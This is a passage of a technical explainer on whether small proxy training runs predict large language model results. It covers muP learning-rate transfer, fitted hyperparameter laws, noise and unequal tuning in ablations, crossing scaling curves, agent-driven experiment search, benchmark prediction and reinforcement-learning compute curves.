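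In practice the two recipes are similar. When muP is written without the output multiplier, it has the same three learning-rate rules as the other recipe and differs only in the initial size of the output weights. Either recipe would cut the hidden-layer learning rate 32-fold in the example above.

Everett and colleagues raise a more serious doubt about the assumption that all n terms of an update push the output in the same direction. If the terms were unrelated, the change in the output would grow only as √n, and the learning rate would need to fall by a factor of √32 ≈ 5.7 instead of 32. Their measurements suggest that the theory often lowers the learning rate more than necessary. They also found that Adam can fail in wide networks because of epsilon, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Gradients shrink as a network widens, and once they are no larger than epsilon, the updates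 shrink too, a problem that would not show up in a small model.

Kosson and colleagues examined the same assumption over the course of training and concluded that weight decay does most of the work. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, usually by a factor of 1 − ηλ, where the developer chooses λ. Kosson and colleagues write the relative change in a layer's output as

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = r · ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖,

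where W is the layer's weights, Y is its output, Δ marks the change in one step and ‖·‖ measures overall size. The factor r compares how well the update and the existing weights line up with the layer's inputs. The muP derivation assumes that r grows as √n, so the relative change in the weights has to shrink as 1/√n to keep the output's relative change steady. A learning rate proportional to 1/n has this effect, because the weights themselves have a typical size of 1/√n.

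When Kosson and colleagues trained language models of different widths, r soon fell to about 1 in all of them. From then on, the relative change in the weights should be the same at every width, so muP's learning rate is too low for wide models. The team attributes the fall in r to batches that are large compared with the width. Such batches are common in real training, but the theory is based on networks of unlimited width.

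Weight decay can correct the error. Updates grow the weights and decay shrinks them until the two effects balance, and ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ). If a developer divides η by 32 and leaves λ alone, the relative updates settle 5.7 times lower than in the small model. Multiplying λ by 32 as well brings them back to the small model's level. Several groups had already found that learning rates transfer well only with this adjustment, known as independent weight decay, and Kosson and colleagues confirmed it with a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. They conclude that muP's lower learning rate matters mainly early in training, where it acts as an extra warm-up. A longer or gentler explicit warm-up gave most of the same benefit.

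This explanation is more convincing than the original one because it rests on direct measurements of r and accounts for a pattern that muP's theory doesn't explain. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites several groups whose results suggest that muP helps mainly early in training unless developers adjust weight decay. Developers had been using a rule whose stated justification holds only briefly. Such a rule can work well in every case tested and still fail at an untried batch size or training length.

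### Depth, training length and mixtures of experts

Target models are usually deeper than their proxies as well as wider. In a network with L layers, a developer can scale down what each layer adds to the signal by a power of L:

x_{l+1} = x_l + L^−α F(x_l).

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared α = 0.5 with α = 1. Both keep the total change per step independent of depth. With α = 1, each layer's addition shrinks as 1/L and the hidden learning rate stays constant, while with α = 0.5 both shrink as 1/√L. But with α = 0.5, each layer's weights change so little in a deep network that the layer learns almost as if it were linear in its weights. Only α = 1 kept the best learning rate stable from 2 layers to 128.

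Dey and colleagues call the α = 1 version CompleteP. It includes the weight-decay adjustment that Kosson and colleagues consider essential. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8 percent less compute than muP to reach the same loss when each method used its best model shape, and 34.4 percent less when the models had 179 layers.

CompleteP also casts doubt on a 2020 finding by Kaplan and colleagues that the best networks were about 100 times as wide as they were deep, a ratio many developers kept. Kaplan's deep networks were trained with settings that suited shallow ones. With CompleteP, networks only about 10 times as wide as they were deep came close to the best loss. However, earlier work by Yang and others had argued that settings cannot truly transfer across depth, and *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes the question as unsettled.

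Training length is harder to handle because the theory behind muP holds the number of steps fixed as width grows. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) finds that at a fixed batch size, the best learning rate should fall as training gets longer. Developers usually increase the batch size as well, and the evidence for that case conflicts. Some measurements show the best learning rate rising with the number of tokens, while DeepSeek reported that it falls. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends CompleteP to batch size and training length, and allows separate settings for each type of component. Its largest runs used 7.2 billion parameters and 143 billion tokens.

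Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer contains many small networks (experts) and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If 8 of 256 experts handle each token, each expert's batch is on average 1/32 of the size the developer set. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) therefore predicts that settings transfer between models that use the same fraction of their experts, but not between models that use different fractions. Its experiments support the first prediction and partly confirm the second. *Complete-muE* (2026) handles changes in the fraction by adjusting first for the width of the active experts and then for the sparser routing.

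Other new designs also need their own rules. Training settings for the normalized transformer did not transfer from small models to large ones until researchers derived a modified parametrization. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) covers models that combine attention with state-space layers. Deriving a rule takes skilled work but little compute, so this is one area where research labour can replace experiments.

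### Fitting a rule to data

Developers can also skip the theory and measure how the best settings change. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 models with different sizes, amounts of data, learning rates and batch sizes. They summarised the best settings in two formulas, which they call the Step Law:

η = 1.79 N^−0.713 D^0.307 and B = 0.58 D^0.571.

N excludes embedding parameters, and B is the batch size in tokens. For 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. Ten times as much data would double the learning rate and make the batch 3.7 times as large.

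The Step Law covers batch size and the amount of data, which muP does not. The two approaches also scale the learning rate differently as models grow. Widening a network 32-fold at a fixed depth multiplies its hidden parameters by about 1,000. For the same amount of data, the Step Law would divide the learning rate by about 140, while muP would divide it by 32 for hidden layers. If the data grew in proportion to the parameters, the Step Law would divide the learning rate by only about 17. Part of the difference arises because the Step Law sets a single learning rate for the whole network.

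Li and colleagues tested the law by training 120 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, with different learning rates and batch sizes. The Step Law's settings came within 0.09 percent of the lowest loss, compared with 0.37 percent for the formula from Porian and colleagues and 0.93 percent for DeepSeek's earlier formula. At a loss of 2.3, an error of 0.09 percent is about 0.002, while an error of 0.93 percent is about 0.02, almost as much as DeepSeek gained from Hyper-Connections.

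But the comparison favours the Step Law, because the test used its creators' own data and training schedule. Li and colleagues show that the best peak learning rate is lower when the schedule ends at a tenth of the peak instead of close to zero. Among the older formulas, the one from Porian and colleagues had the smallest error, and it comes from runs that also ended with a very low learning rate. The test was also a short extrapolation, since the next smaller settings in the experiments were 540 million parameters and 20 billion tokens.

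Li and colleagues present the law as universal, and report that it holds across different data mixes and model shapes, and for mixture-of-experts models. If so, other developers can use it without repeating the experiments. Those experiments took nearly a million GPU-hours, over three times as many as Hugging Face used for the final training of SmolLM3, so few developers could repeat them for each new recipe.

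*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* gives reason to doubt that one law applies to every training setup. Its developers used a different optimiser, Muon, and fitted their own formulas to models with 5 and 10 billion parameters. The result depended strongly on which text they used to measure the loss and on the form of the equation. At a batch size of 33 million tokens, their formula gave a learning rate of 0.00051. The only explicit formula they found in other public reports, for a model called Laguna that also uses Muon, gave about 0.00032 after a rough correction for its different schedule. Errors of this size may raise the loss only slightly, because Li and colleagues found that the loss is nearly flat around the best settings.

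### What transfer saves

Transfer lets developers search for training settings on a small proxy instead of the full-size model, and the proxy need not grow with the target. The 467 tuning runs for the GPT-3 experiment used about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That was 7 percent of the target's training compute, but it would have been about 0.4 percent for SmolLM3 and 0.13 percent for Chinchilla. A careful developer would use more compute than this to check that the settings still work for a target that trains for much longer, but tuning would remain a small part of the total compute.

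The savings apply to one recipe at a time. Transfer can give good settings for a model with Hyper-Connections and for one without them, but the developer still has to train both to find out which is better. Comparing two datasets also requires training on both, and each may need its own learning rate search, because a poorly chosen learning rate can change which dataset appears best.

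## Choosing between designs and datasets with small runs

To compare designs or datasets without much compute, developers usually train a small model with each option and choose the option that performs best. An error that affects both options equally doesn't change their ranking, so a method can forecast scores badly and still choose correctly. Smaller errors can lead to the wrong choice if they differ between the options. Suppose two datasets would lead to benchmark scores of 50 and 51 at the target size. A method that predicts 40 and 41 picks the right dataset despite being ten points too low on both, while a method that predicts 51 and 50 picks the wrong one despite being only one point off on each.

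### Decision accuracy

Decision accuracy is the share of pairwise choices on which small runs pick the option that wins at the target size. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, define it as

(1/|P|) Σ 1[sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)],

where the sum runs over the set P of all pairs (A, B), y is an option's actual score at the target size and ŷ is its predicted score. The bracket counts as 1 when the prediction names the right winner and as 0 otherwise, so flipping a coin would score about 0.5.

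Developers can almost never calculate this for their own decisions, because they would have to train a target model on every option they rejected. Magnusson and colleagues could do it because their target had only 1 billion parameters. They trained models of 14 sizes, starting at 4 million parameters, on 25 datasets with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. The datasets included popular collections of web text, versions without the code or the Reddit posts, versions filtered more or less strictly, and blends. The project took about 820,000 GPU-hours, three times as many as the final training of SmolLM3 took.

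Ranking the datasets with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which dataset would be better at 1 billion parameters in about 80 percent of pairs. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter run used about 2 percent of the compute of a target run. Twenty-five datasets form 300 pairs, so around 60 predictions were wrong. This measure counts all mistakes equally, even though confusing two nearly equal datasets matters much less to a developer than confusing a good one with a bad one.

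The team also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to each dataset's small runs, then chose the dataset with the best predicted score at the target size. None led to better decisions than simple ranking for the same compute. This is a little surprising, because a fitted curve, unlike a ranking at one size, can show that one dataset will overtake another. But fitting a curve takes several runs per dataset and probably adds enough error to cancel that benefit. The eight methods were simple baselines, tested at a single ratio of tokens to parameters, so a better formula might still beat the ranking.

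### Noise between seeds

A random seed determines a model's initial weights and the order of its training data, so two runs that differ only in their seed end up with slightly different scores. Magnusson and colleagues found that for some datasets, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points on most benchmarks, even for models with 1 billion parameters.

Noise of that size can hide a real improvement. Suppose dataset A is truly one point better than dataset B, and a single run's score has a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run on each, the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 2√2 ≈ 2.8 points, and A scores higher only 64 percent of the time. With three runs on each, A has the higher average 73 percent of the time. The developer would need 22 runs on each to be right 95 percent of the time. Averaging over many benchmarks helps, as does considering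 only larger differences, but most changes developers test have small effects.

Using a better metric can take less compute than doing more runs. Benchmark accuracy records only whether the model ranked the right answer first, so a small model that is getting closer to the right answer may show no progress. Magnusson and colleagues instead recorded the probability that small models gave to the right answer, and used it to predict the large models' ordinary accuracy. This raised decision accuracy on two code-writing benchmarks from near chance to about 80 percent. On several benchmarks, decision accuracy exceeded 80 percent with a ten-thousandth of the target's compute. The method did not help on two mathematics benchmarks, and for proxies within a factor of ten of the target's compute, ordinary accuracy tended to predict better.

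A benchmark's usefulness for choosing data depends on how much scores vary between random seeds and how much they differ between datasets. In the 150-million-parameter runs, the exam benchmark MMLU had little variation between seeds, and ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, had a wide spread between datasets, so both gave reliable decisions. With BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions beat chance only when they came from partly trained versions of the target models.

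### Unequal tuning

Running more seeds doesn't fix an unfair comparison. A test that uses the same training settings for every design or dataset favours whichever option those settings suit best.

Research on optimisers has suffered badly from this problem. The usual baseline is AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and inventors of new optimisers have often claimed that theirs reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times faster. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, point out that many of these comparisons took AdamW's learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, so a new optimiser could show a twofold speedup even if it were no better than a well-tuned AdamW.

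Giving both optimisers the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because the best settings can differ. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Tuning can also go wrong. When Sophia's inventors compared their optimiser with AdamW, they did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

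They tuned each of eleven optimisers separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping each change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003. To express the results as speedups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss, used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match another optimiser's loss, and divided that by the data the other optimiser had used. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

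The best choice can also depend on the length of training. The loss curves of two optimisers can cross several times while the learning rate falls, so a comparison halfway through a run may favour the one that ends up worse. The optimiser Muon did best at up to four times Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. This is a concern for developers who use short proxy runs, such as Hugging Face, whose standard proxy for SmolLM3 was trained on 45 tokens per parameter, while the target was trained on about 3,700.

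The ranking of two datasets can also depend on the learning rate. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model on the DCLM web dataset and on a version with more of the repetitive text removed. The original gave better loss and benchmark results at one common learning rate, but the version with less repetition was better on both at a slightly higher rate.

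They explain the reversal with a single training step. If g is the gradient on the training data, g_v is the gradient on the test text, H is the curvature of the test loss and η is the learning rate, then the test loss changes by approximately

Δℓ ≈ −η g_v·g + (η²/2) gᵀHg.

The first term is the benefit of moving in a useful direction, and the second is the penalty for overshooting. Suppose dataset A has g_v·g = 1 and gᵀHg = 100, while dataset B has 0.9 and 50. Changing η alone can reverse their ranking. At η = 0.001, A lowers the loss more than B does (0.00095 versus 0.000875), but at η = 0.01, B lowers it more (0.0065 versus 0.005).

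The researchers propose training the proxies with a learning rate so low that the second term hardly matters, about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ instead of the usual 3 × 10⁻⁴. They tested this on 23 datasets in a project with more than 20,000 training runs. The target models had up to 1 billion parameters, and the researchers tuned their settings separately for each dataset. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between proxies and targets was below 0.75, where 1 would mean identical rankings. At rates below 10⁻⁴, it could exceed 0.92 for all three proxy architectures. A developer who chose a dataset using the standard proxies could get a target loss more than 0.25 higher than with the best dataset, a difference roughly nine times the loss reduction DeepSeek got from Hyper-Connections.

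It is surprising that a model that has barely learned anything can rank datasets well, and there are reasons to be cautious about this result. The supporting proof covers only a simplified type of network. At a tiny learning rate, the ranking mostly reflects how closely the training data resembles the test text. Ten of the 23 datasets were mixtures drawn from a collection called the Pile, and the main test text also came from the Pile. Resemblance may therefore have mattered more in this experiment than it would when a company chooses between two good web datasets.

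The researchers also criticise *DataDecide* for using the same settings for every dataset at a given model size. The settings did change with model size, following a rule based on the work of Porian and colleagues. But the 80 percent figure describes how well small runs predict which large model will do better when nobody has tuned the settings to each dataset, and a company would tune them for its target model.

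### Curves that cross

Even with no noise and perfect tuning, a design or dataset that wins at a small scale can lose at a large one. Let r be compute relative to the proxy run. Suppose the baseline's reducible loss is 1.00·r^−0.050 and the candidate's is 0.98·r^−0.048. The candidate's loss starts 2 percent lower but falls slightly more slowly as compute grows, so the ratio of its loss to the baseline's is 0.98·r^0.002.

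| Compute relative to proxy | Candidate's reducible loss ÷ baseline's | Compute the baseline needs to match the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 50% more |
| 10 | 0.985 | 37% more |
| 100 | 0.989 | 25% more |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 14% more |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 4% more |
| 24,000 | 1.000 | the same |
| 1,000,000 | 1.007 | 14% less |

The curves cross where r^0.002 = 1/0.98, at about 24,000 times the proxy's compute. The candidate is still better at a thousand times the proxy's compute, though by much less than in the small runs, and at a million times it wastes compute.

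Small differences in loss matter because loss falls so slowly with compute that even a 2 percent lead is worth a lot of compute, as the third column shows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, use a linear approximation and estimate that such a lead is worth about 40 percent for the same exponent. An exponent of 0.05 is at the low end. At 0.18, the value Pearce and Song give for reducible loss, the lead would be worth only about 12 percent. The crossing point would not change, because it depends only on the initial lead and the difference between the exponents.

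To predict the crossing, the developer has to measure the difference of 0.002 between the exponents. Suppose the reducible loss at proxy size is about 1 and each measured loss has a random error of 0.003, as small as the changes that Wen and colleagues ignored while tuning. If the developer trains both options once at the proxy's size and once with ten times the compute, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.0028, which is larger than the difference itself. Repeating all four runs eight times would reduce the error to 0.001, but would take as much compute as 176 proxy runs for a single candidate. Even then, a difference one standard error higher would put the crossing at about 840 times the proxy's compute, and one standard error lower would put it at about 600 million times. Runs smaller than the proxy would use less compute, but errors in very small models misled the field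 about model size in 2020.

By the same arithmetic, a candidate that starts 2 percent behind but improves slightly faster with scale can end up ahead, yet Hugging Face's rule would reject it. Some changes, such as the move from LSTM networks to Transformers, seem to help more at larger scales.

### How often rankings change

The 80 percent success rate reported by Magnusson and colleagues implies that relatively few datasets overtake each other between 150 million and 1 billion parameters. But the curves they observed crossed frequently, and they had difficulty separating real crossings from noise. Their target also used only about 44 times the proxy's compute, while the gap was a thousandfold or more when DeepSeek and OpenAI predicted the loss of their large models.

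*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compared models across a wider gap in scale, training them on ten datasets, including single sources such as Wikipedia, and measuring their loss on six test sets. The datasets that led to lower loss in models with 57 million parameters generally did so in models with 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less compute. Models with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less, predicted the large models' ranking of datasets poorly on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA, but reliably on the other four test sets. On some tasks, the small models' losses were informative even when their answers were no better than guesses.

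The same team found a much tighter limit when they used proxies to pick individual training examples. The selected data helped the 760-million-parameter model more than random data did at every proxy size they tried, but the benefit began to shrink when the proxy's compute fell to a quarter of the large model's. Wikipedia and general web text are so different that researchers can distinguish their effects with a tiny model. Selecting examples depends on finer distinctions, as do most of the decisions in a mature training recipe, so the factor of 175 looks optimistic as a general guide.

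Researchers disagree about whether the ranking of optimisers changes at all with scale. Muon, Soap and the related optimiser Shampoo adjust a layer's weights as a whole matrix, while AdamW rescales each weight's update separately. Wen and colleagues found that the best of these matrix methods were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 130 million parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, where the advantage in loss no longer improved benchmark scores. They predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters by extending their fitted curves. If data grows in proportion to model size, a model that large takes about 2,900 times the compute of their smallest models, so the curves would cross after a much smaller increase in compute than in the worked example.

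Qiu and colleagues argue that the apparent crossing is a tuning error that gets worse with scale. They worked out how the learning rate of each matrix optimiser should change with model size, following the logic of muP, and reduced weight decay as the models grew wider. With these rules, Muon, Soap and Shampoo stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage disappeared quickly as the models grew.

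Wen and colleagues tuned Muon carefully, however. They searched for the best settings on models of up to half a billion parameters and extrapolated them to 1.2 billion. When they checked the extrapolation for AdamW with a full search, the extrapolated settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best, or roughly 0.1 percent. By the conversion that Qiu and colleagues use, the loss would have to be off by about 1.2 percent to make a true speedup of 1.4 look like 1.1, so Muon's extrapolated settings would have to miss the best loss by around ten times as much as AdamW's did. That is possible, but it is a lot to assume, and the two studies also differ in their data and training lengths. Both stop below 1.5 billion parameters. The developers of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, used a variant of Muon, but their choice doesn't show how the same model would have performed if trained with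 AdamW.

### Why small runs cannot vouch for themselves

König and colleagues use a framework from the social sciences to describe what can go wrong in such experiments. Statistical validity concerns whether the estimate is reliable or just reflects noise in a few runs. Internal validity concerns whether the change caused the difference. External validity concerns whether an effect found with the scaled-down recipe also holds for the target recipe. Construct validity concerns whether the experiment changed and measured what the researcher intended.

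Small models are well suited to establishing statistical and internal validity, because a developer has enough compute to repeat the runs and can control everything about them. No number of small runs can establish external validity, however. In the crossing example, a developer with only proxy-sized runs would see almost the same numbers whether the exponents differed by 0.002 or not at all. Abilities that first appear above a certain scale are a more extreme case, since there is nothing to measure below that scale. König and colleagues therefore describe a scaling law as a claim about external validity that needs its own evidence.

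Other ways of saving compute avoid the jump in scale but rely on different assumptions. A researcher can fine-tune an existing large model on some data (train it a little further) instead of pre-training a new one on it. This weakens construct validity. For example, fine-tuning on the same documents several times makes a model memorise them more than a single pass during pre-training would, so studies that do this tend to exaggerate how much private information models leak. A researcher can also compare models that other people have trained. But newer models differ from older ones in both architecture and data, and their developers increasingly choose data that resembles the benchmarks, so it is hard to tell what caused an improvement.

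Some experiments fit inside one large run. A researcher can include some documents in the training data, leave out similar ones, and compare how well the finished model predicts the two groups. The difficulty is that every document changes the same parameters, so how well the model predicts one document may depend on the others.

Small runs are still useful. Experience gradually shows which kinds of result hold at larger scale, and König and colleagues consider the evidence for pre-training loss fairly good. But relying on that experience assumes that the next idea will behave like previous ones, so an idea that is unlike them deserves a larger test.

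### Automating the search

AI agents can now run hundreds of proxy experiments. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a coding agent edits the training program for a small language model, runs it, and uses the result to decide what to try next. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up training. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, it trained 11 percent faster. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19 percent performance gain on an internal model after 37 experiments overnight.

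Some critics replied that companies had automated this kind of search for years under the name AutoML. Karpathy objected that the older systems were far weaker than his agent, because it writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can search the internet.

An automated search has all the problems of small ablations, and noise is a particular concern because the search tests so many changes. If all 700 changes had been useless and the test had wrongly passed 3 percent of them, about 20 would have survived. The speedup on the larger model is good evidence that the 20 changes help as a group, but it doesn't show that each of them helps. Prime Intellect, a company that set agents to compete at training a small model in as few steps as possible, later had them remove the accumulated changes one at a time. The most thorough round of removals, which also retuned some settings, cut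 about 20 steps from the record because some of the changes had been doing harm.

Time limits can bias the search as well. The public version of autoresearch gives each experiment five minutes of training on a single GPU. This makes the comparisons fair in GPU time, but it favours changes that help early in training, and early progress is a poor guide to the final performance of a long run.

Karpathy's small-model training project, nanochat, has a partial safeguard against changes that suit only one small model. The project publicly ranks the fastest ways to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Its *Leaderboard* times training on eight GPUs and combines 22 tests into one score. Because that score can be noisy, contributors are also asked to report the loss. The project accepts only changes that should work at several model depths, but a change can pass at every depth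 in the project and still fail in a model a thousand times larger.

Karpathy expects leading companies to use swarms of agents to tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". Testing the promoted ideas could easily take more compute than the search. Suppose agents test 700 ideas at one unit of compute each and promote 20. Testing each of the 20 separately at 100 units, plus one baseline run, takes 2,100 units, three times as much as the search. Repeating every run with three seeds takes 6,300. Testing all 20 together against the baseline, as Karpathy did, would take only 200 units, but the developer would learn only the total gain, not which changes produced it.

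## Predicting benchmark scores and reinforcement learning results

Developers care more about what a model can do than about its loss, and the two don't always improve together. Loss can fall smoothly while a benchmark score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model has to get all of them right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p²⁰.

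| Per-step accuracy | Loss per step (−log p) | Success on the 20-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 85% | 0.16 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% |

From the first row to the fourth, per-step accuracy rises by less than a fifth, while success on the whole task rises 31-fold. A developer who tried the weakest model on 50 such tasks would probably see no successes. Small errors in predicting per-step accuracy also lead to larger errors in predicting task success. If per-step accuracy is 94 percent instead of a predicted 95, the model completes 29 percent of the tasks instead of 36. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, but many useful tasks consist of long chains of steps.

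### Two-step prediction

One way around the problem is to predict a loss first and then convert it into a score. Meta's Llama 3 team did this for one benchmark, the ARC-Challenge science questions. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to eight benchmarks with less compute.

They first measured how much probability each small model gave to the correct answers. The negative logarithm of that probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes, is the task loss. They fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to it, which gave a predicted task loss for any model size and amount of data. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss L to accuracy,

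Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b,

where a, b, k and L₀ are constants. The S shape makes sense because a weak model guesses at random and a strong one can't score above 100 percent.

The ladder had 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. For the second curve, the team also used partly trained versions of these models, which gave about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy values. The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took about 1 percent of the compute used for the two targets combined.

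For both targets, the predictions were within 2 percentage points on four of the eight benchmarks. The average error over all eight was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. When the team predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, the average error was over 30 points, so predicting task loss first is clearly worthwhile. Errors were larger on benchmarks whose loss fluctuated between checkpoints, and the team had already left two especially noisy benchmarks out of the main set.

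The format of the questions also mattered. Bhagia and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the full text of each answer. Many benchmarks instead list the options and ask for a letter, which models can't do until they have several billion parameters. The same questions in that format would have given the ladder almost nothing to extrapolate.

An average error of 4 points is small enough for planning a training run but usually too large for choosing between two recipes that differ by one point.

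### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, tasks on which models below a certain size score near chance and show no trend. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can create the apparent jump. In the 20-step example, the share of correct steps rises steadily from 80 to 95 percent, while the share of finished tasks jumps from 1 to 36 percent.

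This reply supports scoring small models on finer metrics, as Magnusson and colleagues did. The jump still matters, though, because users want finished tasks. The reply also doesn't hold in every case. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some jumps remained under other metrics.

They also counted how often benchmark scores are predictable in practice. An earlier study had reported that scores follow a simple function of the pretraining loss. They re-examined each of its 46 tasks and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly along such a curve. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, varied too much to reveal one, or jumped.

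The 39 percent figure probably makes prediction look harder than it is. Lourie and his coauthors counted S-shaped curves as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate, whereas Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated them with some success. But Bhagia's team chose benchmarks that seemed predictable, and a developer can't always choose which abilities matter.

The text used to measure loss can also change the conclusion. Lourie and his coauthors compared models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. Which dataset seemed to give the better score at a given loss depended on whether they measured loss on web text or code. Experimental setup mattered too. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell with scale in one research group's models but improved cleanly in another's.

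A year later, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, were more hopeful about choosing between architectures or optimisers. They build on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pretraining loss have about the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, even if their size, architecture and settings differ. If this holds, a developer can make these choices by comparing loss alone, without predicting any benchmark score. A developer can't compare datasets this way. Lourie, Cho and colleagues mostly assume that the finding holds rather than testing it.

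Even then, the small models need careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on one with 268 million. They couldn't fit a usable law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Such a search is feasible because a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU, but few researchers had searched that thoroughly.

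### Measuring reasoning in models that cannot yet reason

A small model that never solves a hard problem may still give high probability to each correct step of an expert's solution when given the earlier steps. Measuring these probabilities is close to measuring the 80 percent in the worked example instead of the 1 percent.

rBridge, the method in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, works this way. It measures how well a 1-billion-parameter model predicts the reasoning written by a much stronger model, giving more weight to tokens the stronger model was confident about. With it, the small model predicted the reasoning performance of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters better than proxies 7 to 13 times its size did without it.

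Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, need only the text of the expert's solution. They calculate 80 statistics from the model's predictions of that text, such as how often the model rated the expert's next token most likely, with extra weight on rare tokens. They then learn which combination of statistics best ranks models on some benchmarks and test it on others. Across 18 models and six hard benchmarks, the combination's average rank correlation with actual scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text and 0.33 for rBridge.

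Those 18 models were finished products from six families, some with 70 billion parameters, so the 0.81 doesn't measure how well small runs predict large ones. The comparison also puts rBridge at a disadvantage, because it is meant for pretraining decisions. In a more relevant test, Patel and colleagues ranked the 25 datasets of Magnusson and colleagues using models of 4 to 90 million parameters, and matched the accuracy of ordinary benchmark scores with about a ten-thousandth of the compute. They also predicted a model's later scores from early checkpoints, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

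Given these results, small proxies look much more useful for reasoning than they do from benchmark scores alone. However, the method needs good solutions to learn from, so it can't be used on problems that no person or model has solved.

### The saturating curve in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at reasoning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. The compute used for this stage has grown quickly. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75 percent of pretraining compute, for R1-Zero, a reasoning model released in January 2025. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

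Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a curve for predicting the results. If R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after compute C, then

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the success rate would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. C_mid and B together describe efficiency, or how quickly a recipe approaches its ceiling.

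A recipe can be efficient and still have a low ceiling. Suppose two recipes both start at 20 percent and have B = 1. The faster one has a ceiling of 50 percent and makes half its gain in 2,000 GPU-hours. The slower one has a ceiling of 60 percent but takes 5,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain.

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 27% |
| 4,000 | 40% | 38% |
| 7,000 | 43% | 43% |
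| 16,000 | 47% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 49% | 58% |

A developer who compared scores at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the worse recipe for a long run. Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern when they increased the batch size or the maximum length of the model's answers, which slowed progress at first but led to higher ceilings. They therefore fit the curve to each recipe's early results and compare the ceilings.

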